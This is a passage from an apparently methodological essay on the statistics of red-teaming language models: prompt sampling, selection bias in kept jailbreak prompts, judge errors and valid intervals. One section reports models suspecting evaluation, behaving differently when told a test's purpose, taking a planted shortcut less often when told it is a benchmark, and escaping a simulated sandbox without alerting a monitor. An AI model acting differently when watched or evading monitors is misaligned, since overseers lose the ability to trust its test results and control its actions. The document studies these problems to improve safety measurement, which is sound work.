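When the distribution covers only what the attacker wants, and the wording counts as part of the attacker's method, nobody has to say what a typical jailbreak looks like. Someone still has to decide how common each goal is, and Chouldechova and colleagues contrast two ways of doing so. If the goals come from harmful requests in real conversations with a deployed system, a higher rate for one kind of harm than another means that the system complies with it more often in actual use. If they come from the "rather arbitrary heuristics" of people compiling a dataset, a higher rate may only mean that the prompts in that category were easier to get past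 the model. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

Some prompts in a set don't belong to the population it is meant to represent. Psychologists who design tests use the term "content validity" for whether items belong to the domain that a test is supposed to cover. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to compare jailbreaks, with ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of five technology companies. Without any jailbreak, these prompts had reported success rates ranging from 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% on Vicuna 7B, and between 80% and 94% in some categories. These rates are surprisingly high for models trained to refuse, but much of the explanation is that some of the prompts don't seem harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps,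 and another asks how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that answering many of the 160 prompts would not violate any reasonable reading of the policies. They give a full breakdown for only one category, Political Activities, which they checked against OpenAI's policy. One of its ten prompts was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A recurring flaw was that prompts asked whether the model could or would do something forbidden instead of asking it to do so. If the judge treated every answer as harmful, a model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine prompts would have a 90% harm rate. Adding more prompts of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not correct for the flawed prompts.

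### The case for an imagined population

Many testers report an interval for μ without having a goal distribution. They assume, as Miller does, that the questions came from an infinite, unseen population. The best argument for this assumption comes from psychology and is half a century old.

In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised experimenters who treated their participants as a sample but their words as the whole language. If 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs and recognise the nouns faster, the usual analysis tests whether the result would hold for 50 new people reading the same 40 words. The experimenter, however, draws a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. If a few of the nouns happened to be very easy, a new set of words could reverse the result, however many people took part.

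Clark's remedy was to treat the words as random draws too. An F statistic compares the size of an effect with the scatter in the data. Call it F₁ when the scatter is across people and F₂ when it is across words. (Neither has anything to do with the fixed-set rate F.) Clark recommended a combined statistic,

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂).

With F₁ = 9 and F₂ = 5, both statistics pass the usual threshold of about 4, but min F′ is 3.2, which falls below it. When Clark reanalysed published studies using min F′, some of their results were no longer statistically significant.

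In a safety test, responses take the place of people and prompts take the place of words. A tester commits Clark's fallacy by sending 200 prompts a hundred times each, calculating the narrow margin of error for F, and then presenting the result as "the model's harm rate".

Tal Yarkoni extended the argument well beyond words in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022). In one of Yarkoni's examples, people watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then described the robber were worse at picking him out of a line-up. More than twenty laboratories later repeated the experiment with a great many participants but the same video, so they learned nothing about how much the effect varies from one video to another. Yarkoni showed that if it varies even moderately, the data can't rule out an average effect of zero. Yarkoni objects that psychologists draw conclusions about memory in general from statistics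 that cover only the particular materials they used.

If a red team puts 2,000 harmful requests into one jailbreak template, it has sampled only one template. The data can't show how much harm rates differ between templates, and no formula applied to those prompts will include that variation. Likewise, 2,000 prompts written by one team can't show how much harm rates differ between teams of writers.

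### The case against it

In 1976, Wike and Church replied to Clark that experimenters hardly ever choose their words at random, but pick them by hand for properties such as length and familiarity. Labeling the words "random" in an analysis doesn't change how they were chosen. The objection applies at least as strongly to red-teaming, where people select prompts with a purpose.

By 1999, many psychologists thought they had met Clark's challenge if F₁ and F₂ were each significant. In *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, published that year, Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen pointed out that Clark never recommended this and that it isn't enough, as the example with 9 and 5 shows. They also argued that in many experiments the correction is unnecessary. If the experimenter matches the words in the two conditions, or rotates the same words through both, easy words can't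 favour one condition, and the ordinary F₁ is the right test.

This reply is of limited help to safety testers. Matching works for comparisons, such as two models on the same prompts, but a single model's harm rate has no second result to match it with. Even in a comparison, matching removes only the general difficulty of each prompt. If one model is weak on medical prompts and the other on legal ones, the gap between their harm rates still depends on which prompts the tester chose.

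Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç went further in *There Is No Generalizability Crisis* (2022), a reply to Yarkoni. They argued that nobody can define the universe of possible ways to test a psychological idea, so it makes no sense to treat an experiment as a draw from it. Scientists learn how general a finding is by predicting where it should hold and then checking. A safety tester would predict that a model's refusals will hold up in a new language or on a new topic, and then run the test.

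Economists have had the same argument about data that cover a whole population. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) considers a researcher who has data on all 50 US states, or on every visit to a website. If the researcher asks how an observed average differs between two groups of states, they can calculate the answer exactly, and the standard error should be zero. Researchers usually report a positive standard error anyway, which answers a different question, about a superpopulation from which they treat the 50 states as a random draw. Abadie and colleagues think this is sometimes appealing, but want researchers to define the quantity of interest first, instead of "allowing the mode of inference to implicitly define the object of interest".

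They also show, as Kline and Masten do, that uncertainty can remain when every unit is in the data. If a tester sends every message in a log to a model, F and μ are the same number, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's responses. A tester who instead draws 2,000 messages at random from a log of 10,000 can cut the between-prompt part of the variance by a fifth, because the sample already contains a fifth of the population.

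Neither side of this dispute defends using the margin for F to support a claim about prompts in general. They disagree about whether the wider margin means anything when nobody sampled the prompts from a population. The best argument for the wider margin is that, if these prompts were independent draws from some distribution, it would show how far the observed share typically falls from that distribution's rate. This can help when comparing two models, because if their harm rates are indistinguishable even under that generous assumption, a claim that one is safer in general has little support. But the distribution is unidentified, so nobody can draw more prompts from it to check the margin.

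It helps a tester who reports an interval for μ to ask where the next prompt would come from. If it would be drawn from the same log or generated by the same program, a second team could follow the same rule and get a comparable estimate. If somebody would write another prompt like these, the harm rate depends heavily on who writes it. The tester could estimate this effect by giving several teams the same brief and comparing the harm rates on their sets. This takes more work than adding a term to a formula, but variation between teams can't be measured from one team's prompts.

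### The error of a set that nobody sampled

When the population is real but the sample isn't random, an exact formula gives the error. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived it in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). Take a log of N prompts, of which n end up in the test set, and let f = n/N. Let R_i be 1 if prompt i is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Over the whole log, the average of R_i × p_i is f × F, and the averages of R and p are f and μ. The covariance of R and p is therefore fF − fμ, and

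F − μ = Cov(R, p) / f.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

F − μ = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of p over the log and ρ is the correlation between a prompt's probability and its presence in the set. The formula is plain algebra and holds for any set. Random sampling helps because it keeps ρ near zero, typically within about 1/√N.

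Suppose a log of a million prompts has the same mix as the earlier 200-prompt example. Nine in ten prompts have a probability of 0.02, and the other one in ten, the weak spots, have a probability of 0.6, so μ is 7.8%. Testers find the weak spots more interesting, so a weak-spot prompt is twice as likely as any other to reach the test set. Weak spots then make up 18% of the set, and F is about 12.5%. The next table shows what happens as the set grows, with one response to each prompt.

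| Prompts in the set | Typical result | Chance that the 95% interval contains μ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 12.5% ± 4.6 points | about 46% |
| 2,000 | 12.5% ± 1.5 points | almost none |
| 20,000 | 12.5% ± 0.5 points | almost none |

The larger sets are worse in one respect, because the interval narrows around the wrong harm rate. A random sample of 32 prompts would have a smaller typical error than the biased set at any of these sizes.

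For the set of 2,000, ρ is 0.012. A correlation that small would be hard to see in a plot, but it is about twelve times what random sampling from a million prompts would typically produce. Meng gives the example of a survey of 1% of American voters, about 2.3 million people. If the correlation between voting preference and taking part has a magnitude of 0.005, the survey is about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

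This happens with real surveys too. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined survey estimates of US vaccination in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). One survey recruited people through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week, but its estimate in May 2021 was 17 percentage points too high.

Pollsters can eventually check their estimates against an election or an official count. A safety tester usually can't, because calculating ρ requires the harm probabilities of the prompts left out of the set. But the tester can use the formula to find what ρ would have to be for a claim about μ to hold. In the example with 2,000 prompts, each 0.001 of correlation moves F by about 0.4 points. A tester who finds a harm rate of 5% and wants to claim that μ is below 10% must therefore argue that ρ, which is negative when the set under-represents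 the weak spots, is no lower than about −0.013, assuming σ is roughly right. Knowing how the prompts were selected may be enough to support that argument, but knowing only how many there are is not.

### When the model suspects a test

Meng's formula deals with which prompts enter the test. It takes for granted that each prompt has the same chance of a harmful response in the test as in real use, which may be false if the model can tell the two apart. Let p_i be the probability in use and q_i the probability in the test. The test then estimates the average of the q_i, and its distance from μ is

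(average of q_i − p_i over the set) + (F − μ).

Random sampling from a perfect log controls only the second term.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), discusses results from the institute's pre-release tests of models. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the figures. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that the evaluators were reading that text.

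In 96% of runs, the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, which makes the first term hard to estimate from the test alone. The obvious check is to compare these runs with the rest, but the rest are only 4% of the total and probably differ in other ways, such as having more realistic scenarios. The 96% is not itself an estimate of the first term, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

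Experiments that change what the model is told are more informative, but their results so far are mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studies long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models studied had lower success rates in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

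The usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a case of this, using a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. The result may also be easier to reconcile with Hsu and Arnesen than it first appears, because the added line tells the model both that the task is part of a benchmark and what the benchmark measures.

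These results suggest that the first term can be positive or negative and can change between neighbouring versions of a model. A tester can't assume that a harm rate from a test is a lower or upper bound on the rate in use, or that last year's correction still works.

The model's behaviour can also determine which runs count. AISI tested whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, without alerting a monitor that checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The 45% measures how capable the model is when it tries, because it excludes the 64% of all its runs in which it refused. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it tried and got out undetected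 in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. Neither figure is a rate for the released product, which has its safeguards on.

Sampling more prompts from the same test would not fix any of this. The tester needs evidence from outside the test, such as the comparison with real use that Hsu and Arnesen made and that OpenAI has begun to track. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment. Monitoring has the advantage of using real prompts in their real setting. But it comes too late for a harm that developers want to prevent before release, so the tester must still argue that the prompts and the model's behaviour in the test are close enough to those in real use.

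## What happens when prompts are kept because they worked?

Red teams often save only the prompts that produced a harmful response. The saved prompts may become a test for the next version of the model, or a benchmark for other developers' models. Their recorded harm rate is 100% because of how they were selected. Running them again gives a valid harm rate for the saved prompts, but not for the pool they came from.

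### A thousand candidates

Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate prompts: 900 weak ones with a per-prompt probability of 0.01 and 100 strong ones with a per-prompt probability of 0.5. The tester sends each prompt once and keeps those whose response the judge labels harmful. On average, the tester keeps 900 × 0.01 = 9 weak prompts and 100 × 0.5 = 50 strong prompts, or about 59 in total.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
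| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed share of the kept prompts | 59 / 59 | 100% |
| Fixed-set rate of the kept prompts | (9 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.5) / 59 | 42.5% |
| Fixed-set rate of all the candidates | (900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.5) / 1,000 | 5.9% |

The 100% rate is uninformative because any model that failed at least once would have produced it. A second study of the same candidates would keep a somewhat different set of prompts, and its fixed-set rate would typically be within about two points of 42.5%.

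The tester has also thrown away about 50 strong prompts, half of the total, that happened to fail on their only try. The remaining collection includes nine prompts that hardly ever work. A stricter rule would remove the weak prompts but wouldn't make the observed share more useful. If the tester kept only prompts that succeeded twice in a row, about 25 would remain, nearly all of them strong. Their fixed-set rate would be 49.8%, but their observed share would still be 100%.

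### The winner's curse

Prompts kept because they worked include lucky ones as well as strong ones, so their observed success rate is too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, defines it in several ways, including as the gap between a selected option's estimate and its true mean. Here that gap is 100 − 42.5 = 57.5 percentage points.

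The luck doesn't carry over to a second run, so the share of harmful responses falls towards the true rate, an effect called regression to the mean. A developer who patches the model between the two runs may see the share drop from 100% to about 42% and credit the patch, but the share would have dropped just as much without it.

The size of the effect depends on how much the candidates differ. Let F be the candidates' fixed-set rate and V the variance of their probabilities. The tester keeps prompt i with probability p_i, so the average probability in the kept set is approximately Σp_i² / Σp_i. The average of p² is F² + V, which gives

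F_kept ≈ (F² + V) / F = F + V/F.

In the example V is 0.0216, and 0.059 + 0.0216/0.059 is 0.425, as before. Since F(1 − F) = W + V, where W is the average of p(1 − p), the same result can be written as

(F_kept − F) / (1 − F) ≈ V / (V + W).

The left-hand side is the fraction of the apparent improvement that is real. Selection raised the observed share by 94.1 points, from 5.9% to 100%, but raised the true rate by 36.6 points, or 39% as much. If the candidates were like the uniform set described earlier, V would be zero and the kept prompts would be no better than the discarded ones. If they were like the all-or-nothing set, W would be zero and the kept prompts' true rate would be 100%.

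Animal breeders use the same relation, called the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies it to language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites. A program scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The rewrites correspond to a red team's prompts, and the questions correspond to the responses the team samples for each prompt.

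Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. When the program selected on 16 questions, the final instruction's score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate check with 16 questions, 1% to 51% of the winner's measured advantage over the other rewrites was real.

After the first round, most rewrites made the instruction worse. This aggravates the problem, because when most candidates are bad, one that scores well enough to be kept was probably lucky. Hu and Tang measured accuracy rather than harm, but a red team whose prompts mostly fail faces much the same problem.

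### What fresh draws can establish

Fresh draws are new responses that testers generate from the kept prompts after they finish selecting prompts. These responses give an unbiased estimate of the kept set's fixed-set rate, however the testers chose the set.

To prove this, let H be the full history of the search: every prompt tried, every response and label, and every decision the tester made. H determines the kept set A, which has n prompts. The tester now draws K new responses to each. The model generates them without access to the old ones, so given H, the judge still labels each new response to prompt i harmful with probability p_i. The expected number of harmful labels for prompt i is K × p_i, and therefore

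E[share of fresh draws labelled harmful, given H] = Σ K × p_i / (nK) = (1/n) Σ p_i = F_A,

where the sums run over the prompts in A.

This is true for every possible history, so the selection rule doesn't matter. The tester could have kept every success, taken the ten highest scorers, picked prompts by hand or run an optimisation program. The argument fails for the old labels because H already includes them. Given H, the old label of every kept prompt is 1, whatever its p_i.

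An interval follows in the same way. Once H has happened, the list is fixed, so the fixed-set variance applies. With 20 fresh draws for each of the 59 prompts, it is

(9 × 0.0099 + 50 × 0.25) / (59² × 20) = 0.000181.

The standard error is 1.34 points and the margin is 2.6 points. An interval procedure that has 95% coverage for every set the search might produce also has 95% coverage over repetitions of the whole study, even though each repetition has its own set and F_A.

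The fresh draws must be unbiased, and there must be enough of them. With one per prompt, the margin would be 11.8 points. When Hu and Tang scored their starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, the average bias in the measured gain disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Adding the old labels to the new ones brings back some of the bias. Each kept prompt would then have one guaranteed success alongside its 20 fresh draws, which would raise the average from 42.5% to 45.3%, an increase larger than the margin.

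The result depends on four conditions.

- The model version and settings stay the same. A response that comes from a cache, or from reusing the old random seed, may simply repeat the one that got the prompt selected. If the developer has changed the safeguards in the meantime, the re-run estimates the harm rate of the new system.

- The fresh responses are independent of one another. The estimate would be unbiased without this condition, but the margin could be wrong, for example if all 20 responses came from a single conversation in which the model could see its earlier answers.

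- The judge stays the same and has no selection-dependent error. To interpret the result as a rate of true harm, the tester also needs to know how often the judge is wrong on responses to these particular prompts.

- The tester reports on every kept prompt and drops none after seeing the re-run. Suppose the tester drops all prompts that produced fewer than 10 harmful responses out of 20. About 29 strong prompts survive, with an average of 57.5% in the re-run, though their true rate is 50%. The re-run has become a second round of selection, and the smaller set needs its own fresh draws.

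### Why the candidates' rate is lost

A tester with only the 59 kept prompts and their fresh draws can't recover the original pool's 5.9% rate. If the pool had also contained 9,000 prompts that never work, none of those would have been kept, so the 59 prompts and the pattern of fresh responses would be the same. But the candidates' rate would be 59 expected successes out of 10,000, or 0.59%. The margin of 2.6 points includes none of the uncertainty about which pool the prompts came from.

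Weighting each kept prompt by the number of candidates it stands for is a reliable way to reconstruct the pool when testers set the selection probabilities themselves and record them. A weak prompt has one chance in 100 of being kept, so each one in the set stands for about 100 candidates, while each strong prompt stands for two. The weighted total is 9 × 100 + 50 × 2 = 1,000, which is correct. When prompts are kept because they worked, however, testers have to estimate the probabilities, and 20 fresh draws can't distinguish 0.01 from 0.001. A prompt with the lower probability would stand for 1,000 candidates. The total would also omit prompts that never work.

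Counting the failures is much easier. If the tester wrote all 1,000 candidates before sending any and recorded how many they sent, 59 successes in 1,000 attempts estimate the candidates' rate directly, with a margin of 1.1 points. If the candidates were also a random sample from a stated population, the same 5.9% estimates μ, with a margin of 1.5 points. Neither estimate requires a re-run, but both require the number of attempts, which other people won't have if the tester publishes only the successful prompts.

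### Screening and validation in one study

*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) reports screening results separately from results on fresh draws. Wu and Lim tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses an action from a fixed list instead of writing text. In each of 510 cases, an attacker had planted text in Jev's input to make it choose a particular action. A search program tried 24 further versions of the text and kept a new version only if Jev's reported probability for the attacker's action rose by at least 0.01. At four points in the search, Wu and Lim froze the best version so far and tested it with five fresh calls.

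| Further versions tried | Success in screening | Success on fresh calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 16 | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 24 | 3.9% | 3.5% |

The two columns define success differently: screening required one call to select the attacker's action, while validation required at least three of five fresh calls to do so. The average probability that Jev reported for that action is easier to compare. Over the whole search, it rose by 0.041 in the screening calls and 0.035 in the fresh ones. One case succeeded on all five fresh calls after 16 further versions but on only two after 24.

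### How search collects the judge's mistakes

Wu and Lim didn't need a judge, because Jev's choice of action is a matter of record. Tests of written responses do need one. Let h be the share of responses that are truly harmful. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected judged rate as

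judged rate = TPR × h + FPR × (1 − h).

Suppose 0.1% of responses are harmful, and the judge flags all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags all 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The judged rate is 1.1%, one percentage point too high, and the judge is right about 99% of all responses. But if a tester keeps the flagged responses, 999 of the 1,099, or 91%, are harmless.

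The judge is equally accurate in both calculations. A rate over all the responses includes the 98,901 that the judge correctly passed, so false positives are a small share of the total. Keeping only the flagged responses removes those 98,901, which are nearly all the responses the judge got right.

Many tests also count a goal as achieved if the judge flags any one of several attempts at it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if a judge has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 50 harmless responses to a goal is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. A model that never did anything harmful would therefore have a measured attack success rate of almost 40%.

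In their own experiments, Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to the same attacks on three small models. The first judge counts an attack as successful if the response lacks certain refusal phrases, the second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is a language model that follows written criteria for useful harmful content. An attack that translated the requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% under the phrase-matching judge and 2.7% under the judge with written criteria. Of the 50 responses inspected from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

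Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2. With one response to each request, all three judges gave a success rate of zero. With 100 responses to each, the rates were 100% for phrase-matching, 80% for the classifier and 50% for the written criteria. One person who read the responses informally put the rate at about 42%. More attempts clearly uncovered some real harm, but the phrase-matching rate was more than double the human reader's estimate.

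*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the largest check by human readers. It attacked four models and gave people 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged. By the paper's counts, the readers found 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, but it also reports fewer responses at each step up the harm scale, which fits 22%.) The standard was fairly low, since partial compliance counted as harmful and instructions that wouldn't work could still qualify. One attack draws up to 10,000 responses per request and picks the one most likely to count as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the correction for false positives and the lowest afterward.

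The paper's title refers to four other judges, whose labels for these responses were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses them to check flagged responses. But another judge had already flagged every response in the sample as harmful, which left out the easy refusals, so the result doesn't show that the four judges are equally inaccurate on all responses to attacks.

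False positives are sometimes less common than this. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which studies attacks on AI agents, used judges that checked the record of an agent's actions for a specific effect. Human auditors examined equal numbers of supposed successes and failures and agreed with the judges in 94% of cases at one stage and 98% at another. All the disagreements were false successes, so about 12% and 4% of the supposed successes were wrong. Judging is probably easier when the judge only has to establish whether an agent took a specified action.

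*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated sampling was often less vulnerable to false positives than a single response. Two people checked 400 flagged responses, and most runs contained several harmful responses, so one mistake rarely changed the outcome for a goal. This is compatible with the other findings because the effect of extra attempts depends on how common true harm is. With the same judge as before and 50 attempts per goal, if 10% of responses are truly harmful, 99.5% of goals get at least one harmful response and the judge flags 99.7%. If only 0.1% are truly harmful, 4.9% of goals get a harmful response, but the judge flags 42%.

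### Re-running with the same judge

Having the judge grade the saved responses again achieves little, because it will usually repeat its mistakes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), grading identical responses twice changed only 1% to 8% of the labels. Grading fresh responses is a better check, though whether it helps depends on why the judge was wrong.

Suppose the 100,000 responses scored by the earlier judge, with its 1% false positive rate, came from 100,000 prompts, of which 100 always elicit true harm and the rest never do. The judge's errors could be scattered, so that each harmless response has a 1% chance of being flagged as harmful. Or they could be persistent, so that the judge flags every response to 1% of the harmless prompts and no responses to the others. For example, a phrase-matching judge will probably flag every response to a prompt that makes the model translate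 the request instead of answering it.

| | Scattered errors | Persistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged rate in the first run | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Prompts kept | 1,099 | 1,099 |
| Judged rate on fresh draws | 10.0% | 100% |
| True harm rate of the kept prompts | 9.1% | 9.1% |

In both columns, the fresh draws correctly estimate the share of responses that the judge labels harmful. That share is also close to the true harm rate if the judge's errors are scattered, because most false alarms don't recur, but if the errors are persistent, every false alarm recurs in the re-run.

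A tester might try to correct the judged rate by solving the formula for h:

h = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it for AI judges. They estimate the judge's two error rates from a set of responses that people have also labelled, and widen the interval to account for uncertainty in both. In their simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw labels almost never did.

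The correction remains valid when true harm is more common in the test than in the human-labelled set, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Selection can violate this condition. For scattered errors, the formula gives (0.100 − 0.01) / 0.99, or 9.1%, which is right. For persistent errors, it gives 100%, because the judge's false positive rate on the kept prompts is 100% rather than 1%.

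A judge's error rates can differ between sets of responses even without selection. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined one judge's labels for biology answers from two models. TPR − FPR was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. The correction divides by this difference, so when it is small, a slight mistake in the error rates causes a large one in the result. Fiedler recommends measuring this difference separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

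When harm is rare, even the right error rates are hard to measure precisely enough. If a judge flags 2 of 200 harmless responses, its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%. With a judged harm rate of 1.1%, the corrected harm rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%.

A second automated judge may not be independent of the first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges often agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. At least three of the four judges were right no more than 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges had mislabelled. Nguyen and colleagues add that checking a judge on individual responses isn't enough if its scores will also decide which responses to keep.

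For a small kept set, it may be simplest to have people label a random sample of the fresh responses. Lee and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of human labels is better used for calibrating an AI judge or for labelling the test responses directly. On a benchmark where users choose the better of two chatbot answers, direct labelling gave the lower variance for all seven judges they tried, but on an easier benchmark a calibrated judge did better. If the 0.01 and 0.5 in the 1,000-candidate example are probabilities of true harm, labelling five fresh responses to each of the 59 kept prompts would take 295 labels and estimate the set's true harm rate with a margin of error of about 5.3 percentage points.

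## Can testers choose the next prompt from earlier results and keep a valid interval?

Testers can use earlier results to choose the next prompt and still get a valid interval for the pool's fixed-set rate, if they set each prompt's chance of being chosen. They can favor the prompts that look most dangerous and change the chances after every response. Because they know the chances, they can correct for them by weighting, as we did to recover the whole pool's rate in the 1,000-candidate example. The main condition is that the pool was complete before the test began.

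### Weighting by the chance of selection

The same 1,000 prompts include 100 with a per-prompt probability of 0.5 and 900 with 0.01, so the fixed-set rate is 5.9%. Suppose the tester correctly suspects the 100 strong prompts, perhaps because of their topic, but can collect only 100 responses. They draw 80 prompts at random from the suspected group and 20 from the rest, and send each one once. On average, 40 of the 80 and 0.2 of the 20 produce a harmful response, so the raw share of harmful responses is about 40%.

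Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each label by the prompt's selection probability, π_i. A suspect prompt has a selection probability of 80/100, so its label counts 1.25 times. Any other prompt has a selection probability of 20/900, so its label counts 45 times. The weighted total is 40 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 45 = 59 harmful responses per 1,000 prompts, or 5.9%.

Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, give the general formula, which statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. For a pool of N prompts it is

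(1/N) × Σ R_i Y_i / π_i,

where R_i is 1 if the tester drew prompt i and 0 if not. Over repeats of the study R_i averages π_i, which cancels the π_i underneath and leaves the average of the p_i. Nothing in this argument requires the tester's suspicions to be right.

Suspicions do affect the margin of error, and acting on them too strongly makes it worse.

| Suspects + others sent | Margin for the pool's rate |
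| --- | --- |
| 10 + 90 (same proportions as the pool) | 3.6 points |
| 80 + 20 | 4.1 points |
| 36 + 64 | 2.7 points |

With only 20 ordinary prompts, a single harmful response among them raises the estimate by 4.5 points. In 82% of runs there is no such response and the estimate is around 5%, but in the rest it jumps. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) shows that if the tester knew the p_i, the ideal selection probability would be proportional to √(p_i(1 − p_i)). The best split would therefore make a suspect about five times as likely to be drawn as any other prompt, whereas the 80 + 20 split made it 36 times as likely.

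The method fails if some prompts can't be selected at all. A tester who sends only the suspect prompts gets a weighted estimate of about 5%, whether the other 900 prompts produce harm 1% of the time or 30%. The method also fails if nobody knows the selection probabilities. An expert who picks prompts by instinct doesn't know each prompt's chance of selection, and so can't weight the results.

Prompts invented during the test are harder to handle because they were never in the pool, and nobody can calculate the chance that a tester who wrote one after reading the model's fifth refusal would have written it had the responses been different. The tester can freeze the new prompts as a second pool and sample from it, but the result then describes only that pool. Likewise, a result from a pool of prompts saved because they succeeded earlier describes only that pool.

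### Changing the probabilities as results arrive

The selection probabilities don't have to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues study a tester who has a fixed bank of questions and a budget for asking some of them. They count correct answers, but the arithmetic is the same for harmful responses. In round t, the tester uses everything seen so far to set q_t(i), the chance of drawing prompt i next, and to make a prediction for every prompt in the pool. The tester then draws a prompt, sends it, and computes

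signal = average of all the predictions + (label − prediction for the drawn prompt) / (N × q_t(i)).

Suppose the predictions are 0.5 for suspects and 0.01 for the others, and the tester draws a suspect 36% of the time.

| Prompt drawn | Response | Signal | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspect | harmful | 19.8% | 18% |
| Suspect | harmless | −8.0% | 18% |
| Other | harmless | 4.5% | 63.4% |
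| Other | harmful | 145.1% | 0.6% |

Several of these signals would make no sense as harm rates, but weighted by how often they occur, they average 5.9%. In general, this weighted average equals the average of the p_i. The chance of drawing prompt i is q_t(i), which cancels the q_t(i) in the denominator, so the second term averages (Σ p_i − Σ predictions)/N. Adding the average prediction leaves the average of the p_i. Bad predictions make the signals more scattered but don't change their average.

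The signal is right on average whatever happened in earlier rounds, so errors in different rounds are uncorrelated. The average over many rounds is therefore roughly normal, and the usual interval applies. Wu and colleagues predict results from earlier models' results on the same questions, and get intervals as narrow as those from uniform random sampling with as few as a fifth of the queries. Their coverage guarantee holds even if the prediction model is wrong, but it requires sampling with replacement, so the same prompt can be drawn again. They show that improvised versions without replacement can fail.

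The guarantee is also only approximate because it relies on the normal curve. A standard inequality gives an exact interval, but with 1,200 labels its half-width would be about 157 percentage points, too wide to be useful for a rate between 0% and 100%.

### Why early looks ruin an ordinary interval

This method also requires the tester to fix the number of queries in advance. In practice, testers look at results as they come in and want to stop once the answer is clear. Choosing when to stop based on the results is called optional stopping.

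An ordinary 95% interval misses the true rate in 5% of studies when the sample size is fixed beforehand. If the tester computes a new interval after every batch, the chance that at least one misses rises to about 19% over ten equal batches and about 32% over 50. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the probability of at least one wrong conclusion approaches 1 as testers repeat evaluations.

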